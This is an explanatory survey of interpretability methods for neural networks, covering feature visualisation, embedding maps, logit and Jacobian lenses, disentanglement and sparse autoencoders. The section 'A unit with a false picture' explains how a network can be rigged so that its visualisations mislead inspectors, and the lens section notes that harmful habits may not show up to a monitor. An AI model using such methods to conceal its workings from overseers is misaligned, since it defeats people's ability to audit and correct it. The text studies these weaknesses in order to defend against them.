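If a picture shows what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when an image is altered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

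Each participant saw nine reference images for the unit, or none. Accuracy was 68% with optimised images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including ordinary top-activating photographs, and 60% with no references. People probably did better than chance without references because covering the main object in a photograph tends to matter most. Two of the researchers also took the test, and scored 69% with optimised images and 73% with real ones. The optimised images helped, but no more than ordinary photographs, which anyone can collect without optimisation.

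That experiment used a visualisation method from 2017 and an older network, and the method works even less well on many newer ones. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replaced the usual objective. Their program adjusts an image until its activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those from a set of real reference images. They drew a picture for each class and gave the pictures back to the same network. ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 21% and 29% for two older methods. A separate model that matches images with text recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 69.1% of real photographs, but no more than 13% of the pictures from either older method. The 58 participants in a user study also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand.

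These tests have a weakness because the reference images for the class "pineapple", for example, are photographs of pineapples. A picture that matches them will look like a pineapple almost regardless of which part of the fruit the network relies on. Olah and colleagues had warned that strong constraints can bring back the misleading correlations found in real examples. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, which should remove the grass behind a bird, for instance. But they get the weights from an attribution method, and such methods have problems too.

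### A unit with a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They started with an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1, and chose a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the images that occur during feature visualisation. This is an easy task, because the search begins with noise and never produces anything like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. With a large constant *k*, one can write the rest of the circuit as

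$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and the new unit *A* responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and the optimiser produces a picture of a doughnut. The researchers added a circuit like this to every unit in the last layer, and could make the units' visualisations show each other's pictures or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

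Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image activated the model's face-selective area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. Geirhos and colleagues used this gap to add filters to ResNet-50 that are inactive for natural images and dominate only at higher activations. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

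An inspector could find these additions by examining the network's structure. But *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining the existing weights can also change a unit's picture, without adding any parts. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on feature visualisation alone to check a model from a company that might want to hide something.

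Most developers have no such motive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. If an optimised picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers scored this similarity in each layer, with 0 set to the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 to that between photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to zero, which means that the activations for an optimised cat and a photograph of a cat were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of a cat and a pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

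Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one visualisation method and the output units of one network. Optimised images have strange colours and textures, so one would expect the earliest layers to process them somewhat differently from natural images. The difference in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

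### What the highest point of a function leaves out

Better optimisation would not fully solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues consider a unit whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, and assume that visualisation works perfectly. The user learns which input activates the unit most, which activates it least, and both activations. The user then applies some rule *D* to predict the unit's response to every other input. A rule that always guesses halfway between the two activations can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with exactly the same visualisation for which

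$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds for neural networks in general, for trained ones, and even for functions whose output never falls as their inputs rise. A second theorem shows that the user can't reliably tell whether a new input will give a response closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to the same input. Suppose one computes 0.9*x₁* + 0.1*x₂* and the other 0.1*x₁* + 0.9*x₂*, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both units output their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so visualisations of these extremes look the same. But at (1, 0), the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. If *x₁* were the ward's marker and *x₂* the true sign of disease, both pictures would contain the marker and the sign, and nobody could tell from them which unit mainly followed the marker.

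Among the functions Geirhos and colleagues considered, the guarantee holds only for constant functions and linear functions of a single variable, although the second question can also be answered if the function is known to change slowly enough. Like the theorem about heatmaps, which Bilodeau also helped to prove, this one concerns the worst case, and investigators usually look at more than two images. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the pictures, together with real examples, to explore a model, but using something else to confirm what the pictures suggest. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly argues that investigators should test whether a written description of a unit fits its behaviour. Switching the unit off doesn't test the description, because it shows only whether the model needs the unit.

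### Maps of many inputs

Researchers also draw maps of how a model represents a whole set of inputs. Each dot on the map is one input, such as an X-ray, and its position depends on hundreds or thousands of activations. The two most common methods are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018.

For each input *i*, with activations *hᵢ*, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

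It sets each σᵢ so that every input has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then moves the dots until the neighbours on the map match these probabilities as well as possible. The penalty is much heavier for placing true neighbours far apart than for placing unrelated inputs close together.

Neighbourhoods are therefore the most trustworthy part of the map, though some dots drawn close together represent inputs that aren't close. A cluster's size means very little. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, its σᵢ are also about ten times as large, so the probabilities stay the same and t-SNE draws the two at a similar size. The distance between clusters is also unreliable, because the probability is practically zero whether inputs are far apart or extremely far apart. When set to consider only a few neighbours, t-SNE can even draw clumps in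 random noise. UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours, adjusts for how crowded each area is, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart. The same cautions apply to its maps, and their overall layout depends heavily on where the dots start.

Görgün and colleagues used t-SNE to compare pictures from their method, VITAL, with photographs of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, and VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the correct ones. Pictures from an older method collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs. The plot is reasonable evidence of which photographs VITAL's pictures resemble in the network's activations, but poor evidence of how far away the older method's pictures are. Measuring that distance would require the original activations. Another method's pictures also fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognise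 a dog in them.

For the X-ray model, a developer might colour each dot by hospital. Separate clusters would suggest that the model represents X-rays from different hospitals differently. The developer could check this by counting how many of each X-ray's nearest neighbours in the original activations come from the same hospital. Even if the check confirms the difference, the model's diagnoses might not depend on it.

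### Turning activations into words

With language models, investigators can translate activations into words. These models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds something to this list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix *W_U* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction of the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger with the pseudonym nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer ℓ:

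$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *h_ℓ* is the list of activations after layer ℓ, "norm" rescales it, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent a word in the same direction as the last layer. Early layers often don't, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the method fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

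Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens at the AI company Anthropic to correct for this. They calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one token would change the last layer's activations at that token and at all later ones. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian matrix. They average it over positions and a thousand samples of text:

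$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If *J_ℓ* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text and leaves the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to trust the average by relating it to the best linear prediction of the output and working out the errors when the relationship isn't linear.

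Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens gave the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This suggested that the model was using the idea of a spider. The researchers confirmed it by swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

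### Readable is not the same as used

A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does in a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with different tasks. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in every task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences.

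*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found a similar difference within a single prompt. The study gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the state was typically among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 7, and among the logit lens's from layer 22. Swapping Texas for California at that position made the model answer Sacramento, and such swaps worked for 92% of 40 pairs of American cities. "Texas" was also readable at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there gave the new capital at most 8% of the time. In the Dallas example, this later swap made the model answer "California".

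The failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one, because a swap can also fail when the lens has the wrong direction for a word. In the same study, Jacobian-lens swaps almost never worked on prompts asking for antonyms. Copying all the activations for the new word from another prompt worked 80% of the time, so the model was using the word even though the lens had not isolated it. Words with several meanings had the worst readouts, and Zahedi and colleagues think this is because averaging over many texts blurs them.

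Evidence from other models is mostly encouraging. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open language models by adding a word's Jacobian-lens direction about halfway through the network. In 18 of them, this made the word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. But *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, found the lens more useful for reading activations than for changing behaviour. In Zahedi and colleagues' tests, the logit lens's directions were much better than the Jacobian lens's for changing the model's next word from an early layer, so the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in saying that the logit lens has little use for interventions.

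Some of the most interesting readouts have not yet been tested this way. When Gemma answered simple factual questions with step-by-step reasoning, the correct answer was already the readout's top word somewhere in the prompt for about nine in ten of the questions it got right. For puzzles about putting objects in order, this happened only 5% to 7% of the time. The written reasoning may therefore have been unnecessary for the factual questions, but Zahedi and colleagues did not edit the early answers to see whether the final answers changed.

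A word's absence from a Jacobian lens readout is even harder to interpret than its presence. The lens covers only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the readout doesn't show how its words relate to each other. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that models can carry out well-practised tasks without using the representations the lens detects. They expect the lens to be useful for monitoring models, but they warn that a harmful habit could become so automatic that it doesn't appear in the readout.

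## Can a model's representation be separated into meaningful factors?

Reading a model one unit or one word at a time works badly when its activations mix several things. If each activation in the X-ray model depends partly on the ward's marker, partly on the disease and partly on the exposure of the image, no single number shows how much the marker contributed. A developer would rather have separate numbers for the marker, the severity of the disease and the exposure. Researchers call such a representation disentangled and the underlying properties factors of variation. They have never agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement, but most start from the idea that changing one factor in the world should change only one number, or one small group of numbers, in the representation.

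Developers can train a new model to separate its representation into factors, or they can search for separate factors in the activations of a finished model. Researchers who study language models mostly take the second approach. The same mathematical obstacle applies to both approaches, and it is easiest to see in training.

### The β-VAE

The best-known training method is the β-VAE, a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers *z*, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each latent, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the decoder receives a random draw from each curve. Training a β-VAE maximises

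$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q(z|x)* stands for the encoder's bell curves and *p(x|z)* is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The reference *p(z)* is normally a set of independent standard Gaussians, which are bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second term is a penalty for departing from that reference:

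$$D_{\text{KL}}=\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\big)$$

The penalty is zero only if every μᵢ is 0 and every σᵢ is 1, but then the latent distributions are the same for every image and carry no information. To distinguish between images, the encoder must shift the means or narrow the distributions, which raises the penalty. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty for encoding the same information.

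Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE used four latents for these two factors, while the β-VAE, with β = 150, used two. They suggest that a high β leads the model to encode whatever improves the reconstruction most. To test this, they gave a simplified model the true factors behind pictures of simple shapes and gradually raised the limit on how much information it could pass to the decoder. The model passed on position first, then size, then shape and finally rotation. Since some factors are worth encoding more precisely than others, and each latent has its own standard deviation σᵢ, the most efficient arrangement may be to give each factor its own latent.

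The separation comes at a cost to the reconstructions. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the average penalty into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x)\|p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\|p(z)\big)$$

*I(x;z)* is the amount of information the latents carry about the image, and *q(z)* is the distribution of the latents over all images. Penalising the last term pushes the latents towards independence, as intended. But β also multiplies the information term, so a larger β blurs the reconstructed images, and small objects are affected most. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that a β-VAE with a tight limit on information would ignore a small cube in front of a large background, because the cube hardly affects the reconstruction. On a chest X-ray, a nodule covers far fewer pixels than a change in exposure does, so a strongly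 penalised β-VAE would probably lose the nodule first.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find the true factors from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions that happen to suit the data. Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let *z₁* be the severity of the disease and *z₂* the exposure of the image, and suppose they are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

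$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so *u₁* and *u₂* are also independent standard Gaussians. Suppose a decoder generates X-rays from severity and exposure. We can build a second decoder that takes *u₁* and *u₂*, undoes the rotation, and then runs the first decoder. It generates the same X-rays with the same frequencies, even though each of its latents is an equal mixture of severity and exposure. Unlabelled X-rays therefore can't be used to tell which model is right, however many we collect.

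The theorem shows that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new latent variable depend on every original factor. The factors don't have to be Gaussian, since one can stretch each of them into a Gaussian, rotate them together and then reverse the stretching.

A β-VAE may still work on real images. If factors differ in how much they affect the reconstruction, as Burgess and colleagues supposed, training can favor the true factors over a rotated version. But that is an assumption about the data, and Locatello and colleagues wanted to know how reliable such assumptions are. They trained six methods of the β-VAE family at six penalty strengths each, using 50 random seeds for every combination. The seeds set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Repeating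 this on seven simple image datasets with known factors produced more than 12,000 models.

Disentanglement scores depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in scores, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the other 41%, and a run with a good seed and poor settings often beat one with a bad seed and good settings. No measure that could be calculated without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on a different dataset only 59.3% of the time. A hospital that trained a β-VAE on its own X-rays could therefore get a well-separated representation and be unable to tell.

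Many researchers had also expected a classifier to need fewer labelled examples if it worked from a disentangled representation. Locatello and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement did not reliably improve the ratio between the two. They warn that their methods seldom produced models that separated the factors well, so models that do might still show the benefit.

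### Labels, pairs and interventions

A little extra information removes the ambiguity. A few X-rays with known severity would show that *u₁* is a mixture. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that a very small number of labels, even inaccurate ones, was enough to choose good models from those trained without labels. Using the labels during training worked even better.

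Pairs of images can also rule out the rotated representation, without any labels. Suppose two X-rays show the same severity but differ by Δ in exposure. In the true representation, only *z₂* changes. In the rotated one, *u₁* changes by −Δ/√2 and *u₂* by Δ/√2, so a method that requires one latent to stay fixed will reject the rotation. Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that knowing how many factors changed between the images, without knowing which ones, is enough for the data to determine the factors, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured.

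In practice, the program also estimates how many factors differ between the two images. It encodes each image as a set of bell curves, one per latent, and measures the gap between the two images' curves for each latent. If the gap is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest gaps, the program treats that latent as unchanged. It then gives both images the same averaged curve for that latent, so the latent cannot encode a difference between them. After training more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm, the researchers reported that image pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

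A hospital could pair X-rays of the same patient from different days or scanners. However, the proof requires that, for every factor, there are two pairs of images in which that factor is the only one that stays the same in both pairs. If the ward adds its marker whenever a patient becomes severely ill and removes it on recovery, the marker and the severity always change together, so no pair can separate them.

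Staff could break the link by intervening, for example by adding or removing the marker themselves. In the Gaussian example, if an experimenter holds severity at a fixed value *c*, one true latent is constant and the other varies as before. But *u₁* and *u₂* now always add up to √2*c*, so they are no longer independent, and this reveals the mixture. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that interventions can identify the factors, along with others for data from several environments and for data that change over time.

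Researchers hoped that separated factors would also help with new combinations, so that a model that had seen red cubes and blue balls could handle a blue cube. Locatello, Poole and colleagues found their representations useful under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. But covariate shift need not involve combinations missing from training, which are harder to handle. If no blue cube appeared in training, the training objective doesn't determine which latent values the encoder will assign to one. A classifier that reads colour from the correct latent will still be wrong if the encoder gives that latent the wrong value. A developer who needs a model to handle new combinations should therefore hold some back from training and test on them.

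### Scoring a representation

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores that are still in wide use: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They require data with known factors. One trains a simple model to predict each factor *j* from the representation, and records how important each internal feature *i* was for the prediction. These importances *Rᵢⱼ* add up to 1 for each factor. With *K* factors and *L* features, the formulas are

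$$D_i=1+\sum_{j}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\quad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_i R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

Disentanglement *Dᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Completeness *Cⱼ* is 1 if only one feature helps to predict factor *j*, and 0 if all features contribute equally. The table gives made-up importances for three features of an X-ray model.

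| Feature | Importance for disease | Importance for marker | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| **Completeness** | 0.39 | 0.70 | |

Weighting each feature by its share of the total importance gives an overall disentanglement of 0.82. The average completeness is only 0.55, mainly because predicting the disease depends on two features. Someone who treated feature 1 as the model's whole representation of disease would miss a good part of it.

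Informativeness is one minus the prediction error. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added explicitness, which is highest when the simplest predictor does as well as a complicated one. A representation can score high on both without separating the factors. For example, a linear model recovers severity and exposure perfectly from the rotated Gaussians *u₁* and *u₂*, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1. But all four importances are 0.5, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0.

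### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

Retraining a large language model to get a tidier representation would be extremely expensive, so investigators work with the activations it already has. Single activations are hard to interpret, like the image unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is that models represent far more patterns than they have activations, and so give each pattern a direction that involves many activations at once. Any one text contains only a few of these patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions by rewriting each list of activations *h* as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

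$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *f* lists how active each feature is, and each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero but also makes the active ones too small. For example, if a feature should be 3, (3 − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = 3 − λ/2. Top-K autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* most active features. A typical one turns 768 activations into 4,096 features and keeps 40 of them at a time. To find out what a feature means, people (or another language model) look at the texts that activate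 it most and write a description.

Probes start from the other end, with a concept the investigator already has in mind. A linear probe computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and learns *w* and *b* from labelled examples until *p* predicts whether the concept is present. Like the readout of a lens, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether changing the information in a model's activations changes its output. The investigator replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction, then lets the model finish its calculation and sees how the output differs. The direction can come from a probe, from a column of *W*_dec, or from the average activations for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

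Circuit tracing links features from different layers into a graph of how the model produces one output. The investigator runs the model on a single prompt, notes which features are active in each layer and estimates how much each one contributes to those in later layers. For a feature *a* and a later feature *b*, the usual estimate is gradient times input, or *fₐ* · ∂*f_b*/∂*fₐ*. Removing the weak links leaves a graph, specific to that prompt, that runs from its words through intermediate features to the answer. For the question about the animal that spins webs, it might lead from "webs" through a spider feature to "8". The estimates share the weaknesses of gradient times input in heatmaps, and the autoencoder's reconstruction errors leave part of the calculation unexplained. The investigator therefore has to check the important links by switching features off and seeing whether the later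 features and the answer change as expected from the graph.

### Four known concepts in two language models

Most studies of steering measure only the concept they target, but Mueller and colleagues also measured what else changed. They wrote a grammar that generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also control how often two properties occurred together, for instance by making more of the science sentences positive.

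They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. One was a sparse shift autoencoder, which borrows the idea of paired images by learning from the difference between the activations for two sentences. For comparison, they also trained linear probes and used public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

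The autoencoders scored high on Eastwood and colleagues' measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, which means that most features responded to one concept and that simple probes could recover every concept from the features. They scored low on completeness, which means that each concept was spread over many features. Giving a probe more than about ten of these features generally brought little improvement.

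Steering a feature made the intended value of a concept (such as "science" or "past tense") more likely, but it also made values of unrelated concepts more or less likely. From these scores, the researchers had expected steering to change only the feature's own concept. For each value of each concept, they found the feature that correlated with it best and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value.

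Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in all the other concepts. These are the average scores when science and positive sentiment were almost unrelated in the training sentences, with the best single feature in brackets:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
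| Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

The scores look worse than they are because the denominator is the sum of the changes in seven to nine other values. A selectivity of 0.84 means a typical side effect was roughly 15% as large as the intended effect, which might be acceptable. At 0.25, a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect, so steering a model towards science would also have changed its tone or tense.

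When two features were steered at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the result almost perfectly, with an *R²* of at least 0.98 in every case. The side effects therefore came from each feature individually, rather than from interference between them, and added up when both were steered.

A linear approximation accounts for both findings. Suppose the later layers measure sentiment along a direction *r*. Adding a feature's direction *d*, scaled by α, to the activations then changes the sentiment by α(*r*·*d*), whatever texts the feature responds to. The autoencoder's loss concerns only the reconstruction of the activations, so it doesn't force *r*·*d* to be zero for a science feature, and even a feature that detects science very well can change the sentiment when someone increases it. Adding two directions changes the sentiment by α₁(*r*·*d₁*) + α₂(*r*·*d₂*), which is the sum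 of the separate changes.

Choosing different features did not solve the problem. Other researchers had found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with the features estimated to have the greatest effect on the last-layer probes. The changes were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

The experiment used short artificial sentences, four concepts and small models, and it measured the effects more with probes than in the text the models generated. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum is a large change, and gentler steering may do less damage in absolute terms. But it would be more selective only if the side effects shrank faster than the intended effect. These caveats don't weaken the main lesson that a feature that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to control it.

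### Do two training runs find the same features?

If an autoencoder has found patterns that the language model uses, retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed should find them again. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear, and that rare features vary most. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

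In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested which features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from different starting weights. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, a small language model, changing only those weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs.

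The stable features also contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing some of them damaged both much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, and GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable or unstable with 88% accuracy. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

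Although the individual unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, together they filled much the same region of the activation space each time, so they are not just noise. This resembles the example of the two rotated Gaussians, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

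An autoencoder's design also affects stability. With a similar number of active features, the older design, which uses a ReLU and a penalty, had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for Top-K. However, it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for Top-K. Pooling the features from several Top-K runs and keeping the most stable ones produced a more reproducible autoencoder with nearly the same accuracy, but required many training runs.

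Two runs of a sparse autoencoder can learn the same directions but use them differently. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) say that two runs agree only if they learn nearly the same directions and give each feature nearly the same activity for the same input, ignoring order and sign. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and has to represent the point (2, 1) with two features. It can use 2 of (1, 0) and 1 of (0, 1), or 1 of (1, 0) and √2 of (1, 1)/√2. Both are exact, so an investigator could find the (0, 1) feature active in one run and inactive in the other.

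Nelson and colleagues proved that the ambiguity nearly disappears when the reconstruction is accurate, the features that the autoencoder uses together are close to perpendicular, and the data contains enough different combinations of features. They changed the training to encourage this and had the encoder compute its output over several steps. On artificial data, these changes raised the overlap between the sets of active features in two runs from 11% for an ordinary Top-K autoencoder to 99.7%.

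The improvement did not carry over to a real language model. On Pythia-160M, the same design had an overlap of 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% of ordinary Top-K. A simpler change gave the best result, 63.1%, by letting features take negative values so that one feature can represent a pattern and its opposite. With 40 active features per run, an overlap of 39.8% means the runs share roughly 23 features, and 63.1% means they share about 31. Researchers who base a claim on one feature in one autoencoder should at least check that the feature appears in a second autoencoder.

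### When a sparse autoencoder is worth using

Probes are the better choice for a concept that an investigator can name and label in advance. In an experiment by Mueller and colleagues, they beat every autoencoder at identifying the four concepts tested, and the paper advises using supervised methods for such concepts. Benchmarks it cites suggest that autoencoders are also generally worse than probes and differences of averages at steering.

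In the experiment with artificial sentences, probes became less accurate as two concepts grew more correlated in the training data, with a sharp drop starting at a correlation of about 0.9. In the X-ray example, the marker and the diagnosis have a correlation of 0.90 at the training hospital, so a probe for the marker might partly detect the disease. The developer should train the probe on a balanced set with as many mismatched images as possible. Sparse shift autoencoders were less accurate than probes to begin with, but they kept their accuracy even when the two concepts always occurred together in the training sentences.

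The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they don't need a list of concepts. A developer who has never noticed the marker won't train a probe for it, but might come across a feature that responds to one corner of the image. The features are also much easier to search than raw activations, which had far lower disentanglement scores in both of the language models that Mueller and colleagues tested. Sparse autoencoders don't always need special training data either. Public ones trained on ordinary text identified the four concepts about as well as most of those trained on the artificial sentences. Researchers plant flaws to test whether such searches find faults that nobody has told the investigator about.

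A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. In the stability test, however, very few of those features reappeared with a new seed. The test requires at least one more round of training, but it would identify a feature that exists only in one autoencoder.

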